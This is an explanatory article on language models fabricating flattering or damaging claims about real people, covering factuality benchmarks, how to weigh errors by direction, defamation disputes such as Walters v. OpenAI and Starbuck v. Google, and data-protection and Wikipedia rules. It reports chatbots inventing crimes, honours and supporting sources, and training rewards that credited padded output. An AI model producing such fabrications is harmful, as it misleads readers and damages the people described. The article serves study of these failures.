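# Flattering and Damaging Fabrications About People by Language Models

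## What counts as a flattering or damaging fabrication

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods about real people. A model may credit a chemist with a prize she never won or falsely accuse a mayor of taking a bribe. A fabrication is a specific statement about a real person that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in the evidence the model had. Researchers more often use the word "hallucination", which also covers mistakes about other things, such as rivers, court rulings or arithmetic. The subject of a claim is the person it is about, who may or may not be the user.

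Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Winifred Oakshaw, an invented engineer, and gets this reply:

> Winifred Oakshaw is a British civil engineer, born in Leeds in 1961. She studied at Sheffield and joined a railway company, where she designed footbridges. She won a national engineering medal. A court later convicted her of rigging a tender. She now lives in Wales.

The reply makes ten claims about Oakshaw, and seven are right. It gets her birth year wrong (she was born in 1964) and invents a medal and a conviction. An ordinary accuracy score is the share of claims that are right, which here is 70%. Each error lowers the score by ten points, so it would still be 70% if the reply had invented a second medal instead of the conviction.

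### Why models invent facts about little-known people

Many facts in a biography, such as a birthday, can't be worked out from other facts about the person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how often a freshly trained model should get such patternless facts wrong. For each kind of fact, the bound is roughly the share of those in the training text that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

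Later training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

Some models abstain often, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows how that can fail. The company's researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. Internal features that respond to familiar names turn this default off, so the model answered questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined them for an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently asserted that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen naturally if the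 model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. If fabrication commonly happens this way, the people most exposed are those whose names appear occasionally in the training text, with little information about them.

*FActScore*, the 2023 test described below, found that accuracy fell steeply as people became rarer in the training text, and *PhantomBench* (2026) calls the link between rarity and fabrication well established. How strong the link remains depends on the model. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a test whose entities include disasters and places, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the later GPT-5.4 was only slightly less accurate about obscure entities but produced fewer of the known facts about them. Its precision, the share of its statements that were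 correct, was 0.79 for the most popular entities and 0.76 for the least popular, while its recall, the share of the known facts that it produced, fell from 0.39 to 0.24. In the same experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on both measures as entities became more obscure.

### How testers check a biography

The standard method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had noticed that a sentence is too large a unit to mark true or false: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. So they split each text into atomic claims, short statements that contain one fact each, and compared every claim with a chosen source, in their case the English Wikipedia. For a response y with a set of atomic claims A(y), the score is

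f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in A(y)).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the responses in which it did not abstain.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 a biography to split the text into claims and check them. The version of ChatGPT they tested scored 58% overall, ranging from 80% for the people most common in training text to 16% for the rarest. Claims late in a biography were less reliable than early ones, probably because texts open with widely repeated facts such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

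The definition explicitly assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every atomic claim has "an equal weight of importance". *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, restates the last assumption unchanged. Equal weighting is a reasonable simplification for measuring a model's overall accuracy, but it means that a claim about Oakshaw's conviction counts the same as one about her birth year.

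Min and colleagues looked closely at 30 errors by PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. They sorted the errors by how each one conflicted with Wikipedia, such as whether a single sentence contradicted the claim or the conflict emerged only from reading the whole page. Several of the printed examples are flattering. The system said the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year, when he was named Pitcher of the Week, and it credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with charitable donations that his Wikipedia page does not mention. These few examples cannot establish whether the system tends to flatter people or damage them, and the researchers did not set out to measure that.

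AI companies now run the same procedure with models in place of the freelancers. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a model list the relevant factual claims in each response to FActScore's prompts. Other copies of that model then looked up the claims on the web, in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of its claims wrong on the biographies, and its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports 1.0%. These rates are much lower than those from 2023, but they aren't directly comparable, since the open web can confirm many true statements that a single encyclopedia leaves out.

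OpenAI also separated major from minor errors in a test on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, but it did not separate flattering errors from damaging ones. Its 2026 tests do not make this distinction either. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. Its "high stakes" prompts are medical, legal and financial, with no separate set for claims about people. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one.

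Developers also use claim-by-claim scores as training rewards, which makes flaws in the scores matter more. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods for training models to be factual and found that VeriScore, a common scoring tool, gives credit for true claims even when they are repeated or irrelevant. One method's reward had the same flaw, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained with it contained such padding.

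The tool in that study gives a true claim the same "unsupported" label as a false one if its search finds no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that answered at length. Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the tool had been right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Because some rejected claims are not fabrications, anyone counting flattering and damaging fabrications has to check the rejected claims again.

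Tests differ in how they handle claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *It's All Training* (2026) has its judge sort claims into supported, contradicted and inconclusive. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a benchmark of obscure political facts, instructs its checking model to choose "likely_true" when the evidence is thin or ambiguous. That leniency does little harm when the claim is a graduation date, but it would also pass an allegation of bribery, which is the kind of claim that most needs a source.

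All of these tests need something to check the answers against, which tends to exclude private individuals. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus avoided this problem by asking roughly thirty models for his own biography and marking the answers from his own knowledge. Thirteen models made no mistakes, while Grok-4 made at least nine.

### Direction and its hard cases

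A claim's direction, which some papers call valence, is flattering if the claim would raise the subject's standing in the eyes of an ordinary reader, damaging if it would lower it, and neutral if it would leave it unchanged. Monperrus reports that several models falsely credited him with winning a European Research Council grant, and one with being an ACM Distinguished Scientist, an honour for computer scientists. Both claims are flattering. He also reports neutral errors. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and one listed photography as a hobby, though it is not one of his. His ranking counts each of these errors, flattering or neutral, as one incorrect fact.

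Existing classifications of hallucinations only incidentally distinguish flattering fabrications from damaging ones. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists "Defamation/misinformation" under ethical violations but has no class for undeserved praise. An invented medal would presumably fall under incorrect facts or fabricated information, as would a wrong birth year.

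Many claims can't be classed as flattering or damaging by how an "ordinary reader" would take them, because ordinary readers disagree. Monperrus also found what he calls "false advocacy claims", and whether it helps or hurts a person to have campaigned for something depends on who is reading. In a divided town, a claim that Oakshaw belongs to a nationalist party would raise her standing with half the residents and lower it with the rest. An invented religious conversion might please one congregation and alienate another, and in some countries it could put her in danger.

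A tester could judge audience-dependent claims by how the subject's own community and colleagues would see them, but testers seldom know this. Calling the claims neutral would be worse, because it would put a claim that might lose someone a job in the same category as a wrong birth year. It is probably safest to give these claims their own category and leave them out of both the flattering and the damaging totals.

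Mixed claims are easier to classify when they can be split into atomic claims. "She rebuilt her career after a prison sentence," for example, contains one damaging claim and one flattering one. "A jury acquitted her of fraud" is harder to split. An acquittal is good news for someone who stood trial, but Oakshaw never did, so the sentence counts as damaging because it raises a suspicion of fraud and most readers would probably think a little less of her for it.

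Some errors make a bad fact milder. If a court convicted a man of armed robbery and a model's output lists the crime as shoplifting, the mistake works in his favour. The definition above considers only the claim itself, so this one still counts as damaging. A study that compared each claim with the truth would label it flattering, so two studies could disagree about whether a model's errors tend to flatter or damage people simply because they define direction differently.

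Omitting a fact can flatter or damage a person as much as inventing one, but it is a different fault from fabrication, and a score based on the claims in a text cannot detect it. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England in which nearly every statement is correct, but which never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

### Which way models err, and how much each error should count

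Measurement can show whether models invent more medals than convictions, and whether that changes when the subject is the user. How much each error should count is a separate question. Measurement helps there too, since harm is partly a matter of fact, but the answer also depends on what one thinks people are owed. An invented crime can lead to a lawsuit, and an invented medal can win someone a job over a better candidate. Counting these errors doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other. FActScore weights errors equally, which is already one answer. A score that multiplies each error by a number for the harm it can do would be another.

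Flattering and damaging errors can be compared by volume or by conditional error rate. Volume is the number of false claims a model makes in a given direction, and the conditional error rate is the share of its claims in that direction that are false. For example, a hypothetical model might make 400 flattering claims about people, 80 of them false, and 20 damaging claims, 4 of them false. It makes 20 times as many flattering errors as damaging ones, but its error rate is 20% in both directions. The volumes differ only because the model, like most biographies, praises far more often than it accuses, so the difference doesn't show that its praise is less reliable.

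The two measures can also point in opposite directions. In the table, model A is the one just described, and model B is also invented.

| | Flattering claims | False among them | Damaging claims | False among them | Accuracy over all 420 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 80 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80% |
| Model B | 400 | 40 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 88% |

Model B still produces four false compliments for every false accusation, but half of its accusations are false, compared with a tenth of its compliments. Its overall accuracy is better than model A's, so a developer who looked only at that score would prefer model B and get ten false accusations instead of model A's four.

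The right measure depends on what you need to know. Someone worried about how much undeserved praise is in circulation needs the number of flattering fabrications. An employer who has just read a model's claim that a job applicant has a conviction needs the conditional error rate for damaging claims. The number of awards the model fabricates doesn't help the employer judge that claim.

The conditional rate is also much harder to estimate for damaging claims than for flattering ones, because there are so few damaging claims to check. If 4 of 20 damaging claims are false, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, compared with about 16% to 24% if 80 of 400 flattering claims are false. To estimate both rates equally precisely, a tester would need about twenty times as many biographies, or would have to ask about wrongdoing directly. But a model asked about someone's crimes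 may well invent different things from one given only a name.

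## The case for weighing damaging fabrications more heavily

The main reason for a score to count an invented conviction more heavily than an invented medal is that the conviction can do the subject more harm. Winifred Oakshaw may have an awkward conversation at work if her colleagues read about an invented medal, but if a council reads, falsely, that she rigged a tender, it may never hire her again, and she may not find out why.

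People who use chatbots accept some risk of error. They choose the tool, usually see a notice that it makes mistakes, and can check an answer before acting on it. Oakshaw did not choose to take that risk, and the notice protects her only if the reader heeds it. She did not consent to the fabricated medal either, so lack of consent alone cannot justify weighing damaging fabrications more heavily. But imposing a serious risk on someone without their consent needs a much stronger justification than imposing a trivial one, and giving somebody else a quick answer is a poor reason to risk a person's livelihood.

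Someone whom a chatbot accuses also has little chance to answer. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so the person it accuses will probably hear of it and can demand a correction, but a chatbot's answer may appear on only one screen and then disappear. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of a false accusation only because people who had read it told him. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with an "AI Overview", a summary that Google's search engine generates and often places above its links, and cancelled one of his concerts. If the organisers had booked another musician without telling him why, he would not have known there was anything to correct. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million, alleging that the summary listed convictions for sexual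 assault and for luring a child online, according to Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. He then ended the suit, and 105.9 The Region reports that no court tested his claims.

Even a subject who finds out may struggle to undo the damage. People will believe Oakshaw if she disowns the medal, but some will doubt her if she denies the conviction, because a guilty person would deny it too. Psychologists have also found that readers tend to give bad information about a person more weight than good.

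The argument is that damaging fabrications do more harm on average, and to people who can do little to protect themselves, so a score should give them more weight. Some flattering fabrications can still be worse than some damaging ones. An invented medical degree, for example, probably does more harm than an invented speeding fine.

### How defamation law builds in the asymmetry

Defamation law gives people a remedy for false statements that harm their reputations. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove four things: a false statement of fact that would lower the claimant's reputation, its communication to at least one other person (which lawyers call publication), fault on the defendant's part, and damage caused by the statement.

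A defamation claim first requires a statement that lowers the person's reputation. An invented medal does not do this, so Oakshaw has no claim, however careless the company was and however many people read about the medal. An invented conviction easily meets the requirement.

How much fault she would then have to prove depends on how well known she is. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than it should have. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a public figure must eventually prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and must prove it of the people in the organisation responsible for the statement, which is difficult when a model wrote the words and no employee saw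 them.

Many American states make damage easier to establish for some accusations, traditionally including those of serious crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se. In Delaware, someone suing over such an accusation need not prove specific financial losses, known as special damages. Under that rule, Oakshaw would not have to find the council that decided against hiring her. The rule, which has no equivalent for praise, makes sense if such accusations usually do harm and the people who act on them seldom say so.

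Not every jurisdiction presumes damages. Adams notes that Tennessee's highest court has rejected presumed damages, though evidence of humiliation or emotional distress can be enough there. England requires proof that a statement has caused serious harm or is likely to. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a claimant would struggle to meet that test if only one person saw the output and did not believe it. These jurisdictions differ on how to establish damage, but all limit defamation to statements that lower a reputation.

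American law occasionally gives a remedy for false praise. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner* (1967), New York's highest court upheld an award to the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn over an admiring and largely invented biography, which credited him with a Bronze Star he had not won. Spahn sued under a privacy statute that restricts the commercial use of a person's name, and he did not have to show that the book had lowered his reputation. The case supports the idea that people have some claim against invented stories about themselves, whether flattering or damaging, but it doesn't suggest that the invented medal hurt Spahn as much as an invented criminal conviction would have.

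The fault requirement also limits how far the law supports a heavier penalty for damaging fabrications. Courts make public figures prove actual malice because easier lawsuits would deter people from publishing true criticism. The law therefore leaves some false accusations without a remedy in order to protect true ones, and a score that penalized damaging errors without limit would disregard that protection.

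### The disputes so far

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that long-standing general rules can handle harms from new technology without special statutes. Judges in the American cases below have so far used those rules and reached few final answers.

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, complained that ChatGPT said he had been convicted and imprisoned for taking part in a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes, his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the output. He had dropped the matter by February 2024, mainly because of the cost, and no court considered whether OpenAI was liable. By then OpenAI had changed what newer versions of ChatGPT produced about him, while an older version returned an error message.

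Mark Walters, an American radio host, took his case to judgment and lost. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, and produced a summary only after further queries. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it.

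A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which the law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out with quotations:

- **No statement of fact.** Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT could invent things. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it.
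- **No fault.** Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. The court answered that this would make developers liable for any error, "no matter the care" they took. Nor could Walters show actual malice, since he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading.
- **No damages.** Walters conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual damage.

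On the last ground, Walters had argued that the court should presume damage because the output accused him of a crime. This presumption spares claimants from having to prove a harm that is likely but hard to document. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, his own testimony that no harm had occurred rebutted the presumption.

The ruling in OpenAI's favour leaves some questions open. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew ChatGPT's weaknesses and quickly became suspicious, so he was far better placed to catch the error than most readers would be. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust these systems at work. Goldman points out that if courts measure care by the industry's usual practice, OpenAI will nearly always pass, because it largely sets that practice.

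Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the rest more believable to a neighbour. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority instead of going to court, relying on the European rule that personal data must be accurate. A defamation claim would have been difficult because Holmen was the only person known to have read the answer.

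The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The parties settled that August for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI. Because they settled, the court did not rule on the legal questions.

Starbuck then sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October of that year, including false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order. He says Google's models invented sources to support such claims. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that he suffered damage, or that Google acted with actual malice, but it did not argue that the statements were true.

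In July 2026 Judge Adams rejected all three arguments and let the case continue. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the claimant could possibly win. Starbuck said two people had approached him after reading false claims from Google's AI, and his lawyers had written to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 outputs appeared. If the responsible employees knew about the falsehoods and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck also said he feared an attack on himself or his family. Adams found this fear sufficient to show damage even under Tennessee's stricter rule, so she did not have to decide which state's law applied.

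Some of the allegations look much weaker than others. Starbuck relied on one of Google's own AI tools for his claims that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him and that Google had deliberately biased its system against him. Adams called the bias claim "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. When Starbuck filed the suit, the law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, that the chatbot's "admissions" were red herrings. A model that invents crimes can just as easily invent a confession by its maker. Volokh thought the notices to Google were a more serious basis for liability.

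Adams left most of the hard questions for later. She made no finding on what Google's disclaimers said or who saw them. She also took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. Walters had reached the same stage in January 2024, when the Georgia court refused to dismiss his case. Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons for the refusal, and Walters lost sixteen months later.

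James Keene's case against Google involves more ordinary readers, people searching for his net worth. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, and his conviction was expunged. He alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews showed these readers statements that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the claim to proceed on three statements about a life sentence, but not on a fourth, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is much closer to his history. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

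Google argued that readers could have checked the Wikipedia page each summary cited, which did not contain the false statements. Durkin was unpersuaded because he thought a citation would make an ordinary user more confident in the summary's accuracy, and that many would not click through to check. He distinguished *Walters* because Riehl had knowingly asked a chatbot for a piece of work and received repeated signs that it was unreliable, while someone who types a name into Google expects facts. As in Starbuck's case, the effect of any disclaimer remains undecided.

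Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that an overview was still describing him in late September as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and that another in July called him a drug and gun dealer. He says he never sold guns. He also says that Google apologised after his first complaints in 2025 but failed to fix the problem over seventeen months, which he offers as evidence of actual malice. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny's report appeared the next day.

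Both surviving cases against Google therefore depend heavily on warnings that the claimants say they gave. Relying on warnings does little for someone who doesn't know what a model has produced about them. If Oakshaw counted as a public figure, she might lose a contract over the first fabricated conviction and could still have trouble proving that anyone at the company knew or suspected it was false.

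A German case about companies concerns a related question, whether an AI summary counts as the search engine's own statement. In 2026 a Munich court considered AI Overviews that wrongly connected two publishers with suspected fraud. Google argued that it had not adopted the third-party material as its own (UTS, 2026). The court disagreed, finding that the summaries went well beyond a list of links because they combined material from several sources into an independent answer (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The order is a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*).

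### What lawsuits leave out

All of these disputes are about accusations. Someone credited with an invented medal has no defamation claim, has usually lost nothing and may be quite pleased, so the court records would look much the same even if flattering fabrications were far more common. We therefore can't conclude from these disputes that models accuse people more often than they flatter them.

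Collections of AI incidents probably have a similar bias. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next*, drew 9,705 entries from three repositories of publicly reported incidents, with one media article representing each entry. News outlets are more likely to report that a model invented a murder conviction for someone than that it invented a fellowship.

The selection also affects which accused people become known. Of the six, only Holmen is a private individual. Hood, Walters, Starbuck, Keene and MacIsaac all had some public profile, and most could afford lawyers, though Hood gave up because of the expense. The little-known people whom models most often get wrong are less likely to attract a reporter or afford a lawsuit.

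A defender of heavier weights can accept all of this, because the argument is about how much harm each error does, not how common it is. The hypothetical model A from the previous section made 80 false compliments and 4 false accusations. If a false accusation does 30 times as much harm as a false compliment, the 4 accusations do as much harm as 120 compliments, which is more than the 80 did. If the ratio is only 10, they do as much harm as 40 compliments, and the compliments do more harm in total. Frequency affects which kind of error does more harm overall, but each accusation should count for more than each compliment in both cases.

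Lawsuits are also poor evidence about harm per error. People sue over the worst accusations, so the cases are a poor guide to the average one. Even among these, the harm varies widely. Walters admitted that he had suffered none, MacIsaac lost a concert, and Starbuck alleges that he fears for his family's safety. No court had awarded damages in the five disputes that 報新聞 followed up to 15 November 2026, which include Hood's, Walters's and both of Starbuck's. Most false accusations by chatbots may reach a single reader who doubts them or doesn't care. But the most harmful ones may never come to light, because an employer who believes a false report of a conviction has no reason to mention it to the applicant. The cases show that a false accusation can do serious harm, but we can't derive a ratio of 10 or 30 from them.

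The law's asymmetry is good evidence that societies regard false accusations as worse for their subjects than false compliments. It isn't enough to justify a heavier weight in a score, because defamation law exists to protect the person a statement is about. It doesn't cover an engineer who loses a job to a rival with an invented medal. Justifying the heavier weight also requires showing either that the harm to subjects outweighs the harm to everyone else, or that a developer has a greater duty to the person its model describes than to the people who rely on the description. The second claim has some support, because readers can check an answer, while subjects often don't know it exists. That reason is weaker when the other person harmed is the engineer, who never saw the answer either.

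## The case for treating flattering fabrications as equally serious

The opposite view starts from that engineer's case. A false compliment can harm people who rely on a chatbot's account of someone, or who compete with that person, as much as a false accusation can.

### Who pays for false praise

Suppose a council is choosing between footbridge designs by two fictional designers, Winifred Oakshaw and Daniel Marsh, and Marsh's is slightly better. If a chatbot fabricates a conviction for Marsh, the council hires Oakshaw. If it instead fabricates a medal for Oakshaw, the council may also choose her. Either way, Marsh loses a contract he should have won and the town gets the worse bridge.

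Marsh might also lose his next contract because of the conviction, whereas Oakshaw's medal would not affect his chances unless she bid for that contract too. But she would be credited with the medal in every later competition, and each time someone else may lose. The total loss could be similar, but spread over several people who have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

An invented conviction is probably much more likely than an invented medal to change the council's mind, since most employers treat medals as a bonus. This argument for giving damaging fabrications more weight is less convincing for qualifications. Many employers reject anyone without them, so an invented one can put a candidate on a shortlist she would otherwise have missed.

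For a patient, the flattering error is often the worse one. If a chatbot falsely reports that a surgeon has a record of malpractice, the patient will probably find another surgeon, which is unfair to the first but does the patient little harm. If it falsely reports that the surgeon has specialist training, the patient may agree to an operation the surgeon should not perform. False credentials tend to make readers too trusting, which is usually more dangerous for them than the caution that false accusations tend to produce. A nursery faces the same danger if a chatbot reports that an applicant passed a background check that never took place.

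The previous section's argument from consent covers Marsh as well as Oakshaw, since neither of them chose to use the chatbot.

The harm to voters is harder to assess. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of nearly 500 election contests by Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended the Republican in 92% of them. When the researchers cut off its web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its advice depended heavily on what it found there. The study shows that a chatbot will often tell people whom to vote for, and an invented war record could affect that advice at the expense of the other candidate. But because the study looked at recommendations rather than invented facts, it doesn't show that false praise has moved any votes.

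### Errors that nobody reports

Developers learn about many errors from complaints, and people complain about false accusations. Brian Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI about the made-up bribery conviction, and newer versions of ChatGPT stopped producing it. Oakshaw has much less reason to complain about a made-up medal, even if she hears of it.

Fixing only the errors that people complain about could leave a model with mostly flattering ones. Suppose a model repeatedly makes 100 false accusations and 100 false compliments, each about a different person, and half of the people in each group find out. If 40 of the 50 who find an accusation complain, but only 2 of the 50 who find a compliment do, and the developer fixes every error reported, then 60 accusations and 98 compliments remain.

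A false compliment that stays in circulation also has more time to spread. Someone may copy the claim about the medal from a chatbot into a conference programme, and a search-based model may later cite the programme as evidence. Wikipedia's policy on living people, discussed below, warns against a similar problem called "circular reporting", in which a publication takes a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the publication to support the same claim.

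The argument that flattering errors last longer because they draw no complaints is weaker if complaints don't get errors fixed quickly. James Keene alleges that Google failed to fix its false statements about him for seventeen months after he first complained. If that is typical, false accusations persist too. The argument also doesn't show that a single false compliment, read once by one person, is as bad as a single false accusation. It does give testers a reason to look for flattering errors, since complaints won't reveal them, and to count the extra readers an error reaches when it goes uncorrected for a long time.

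### Rules that apply in both directions

The remaining argument holds regardless of who gets hurt. A person who asks about Oakshaw wants to know what is true of her, and an answer with an invented medal fails that person in the same way as one with an invented conviction. Oakshaw arguably also has a claim to an accurate account of her life. Some existing rules require accuracy about people whether or not an error flatters them.

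The clearest support for this view is in European data protection law. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person, so it includes a claim that someone won a medal as well as a claim that they were convicted of a crime. Neither article requires the person to show that the error damaged their reputation.

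*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes a fabrication that may be easier to challenge under data protection law than as libel. Reuben Binns, a professor at Oxford, learned that a website had quoted him as a Cambridge professor on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. He had never spoken to the site. The paper assumes, without proof, that ChatGPT wrote the quotation, a bland remark about robots lacking emotions. To claim libel, Binns would have to argue that the quotation hurt his reputation by associating him with a dubious website. Under data protection law, it could be enough that he did not say it and does not work at Cambridge.

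Binns and Edwards think the rights to rectification and erasure may protect people better than libel law does, though they note that researchers are still working out whether developers can technically comply. It is hard to remove one false statement from a model that generates each answer afresh.

The GDPR only partly supports treating flattering and damaging fabrications as equally serious. Its duty of accuracy covers both, but regulators must consider how much damage people suffered when they set a fine, so the penalties can differ. The right to rectification also belongs only to the person the data describe. Oakshaw can demand that a company remove her medal, but Marsh cannot, even though he lost the contract. A regulator can investigate without waiting for Oakshaw to act, which helps a little.

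Wikipedia has a similar rule for its volunteer editors. Under the May 2024 wording of its biographies of living persons policy, they must immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it is unsourced or poorly sourced, "whether the material is negative, positive, neutral, or just ...". Whoever adds a claim has to provide the evidence for it. Editors are also told to avoid both overstatement and understatement, and to beware of overly promotional content.

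This rule covers both praise and accusations, but only when they are contentious, and editors may not think to challenge a plausible claim that someone won a medal. The policy also has stricter rules for damaging material, with no equivalents for praise. Editors should delete a page at once if it is unsourced, negative in tone and has no acceptable earlier version. They must seriously consider leaving out even a well-sourced suggestion that someone who is not a public figure committed a crime, unless a court has convicted that person. They should also take special care with anything that might hurt a little-known person's reputation.

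Both sets of rules suggest that the same duty can apply in two cases even if breaching it is worse in one. A borrower has the same duty to repay £5 as £5,000, but failing to repay the larger sum is worse. Someone who thinks people have a right to accuracy in both flattering and damaging claims can therefore still accept a heavier weight for the invented conviction. To reject that weight, they need to show that false praise does comparable harm.

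### A baseball player's invented biography

Warren Spahn's lawsuit, mentioned in the previous section, shows how far American courts will go against a flattering biography. Milton Shapiro wrote a children's book, *The Warren Spahn Story*, without interviewing Spahn, his family or any player who knew him. The publisher, Julian Messner, sold about 16,000 copies at $3.25 each.

Jacob Markowitz, the trial judge, listed some of the inventions in 1964. The book falsely said that Spahn had received a Bronze Star, run into enemy fire and been in charge of repairs to the bridge at Remagen, in Germany. It also made up much of his private life. In the book he surprises his fiancée at her door on his return from Europe, but he had telephoned ahead and she met his train. Some of the inventions were unflattering, such as the portrayal of him as frantic during his wife's pregnancy and as "obviously on the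 verge of a breakdown".

Markowitz called the false heroics embarrassing, found that the book had caused Spahn humiliation and mental anguish, and awarded him $10,000 and an injunction against further publication. Praise can evidently hurt its subject, at least when his teammates and fellow veterans know it is false.

Spahn sued under section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which is narrower than a right not to be misdescribed. It lets people sue anyone who uses their name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The legislature passed it in 1903, after the state's highest court had ruled that New York recognised no general right to privacy. Judges later exempted news and other factual reporting, since otherwise nobody could write about a public figure without permission. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc*, Keating (1966) explained for the state's highest court that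 this exemption would have covered a factual biography of Spahn but did not cover a fictitious one, which simply used his name to sell books.

In *Julian Messner, Inc., v. Spahn* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the New York judges to reconsider it in light of *Time, Inc. v. Hill*, a recent ruling on free speech and privacy. They reached the same result, four to two, under a stricter test. Keating (1967) held that a public figure must show that the account of his life contained "material and substantial falsification" and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Spahn easily met this test. The publisher admitted to invented dialogue and imaginary incidents, and the Army had told Shapiro that Spahn had not earned the Bronze Star, though it warned him that its records were not completely accurate.

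Judge Bergan argued in dissent that fiction about a public figure should not be grounds for a lawsuit unless it actually damages him. The majority rejected this position, which is close to the view that only harm to the subject should count.

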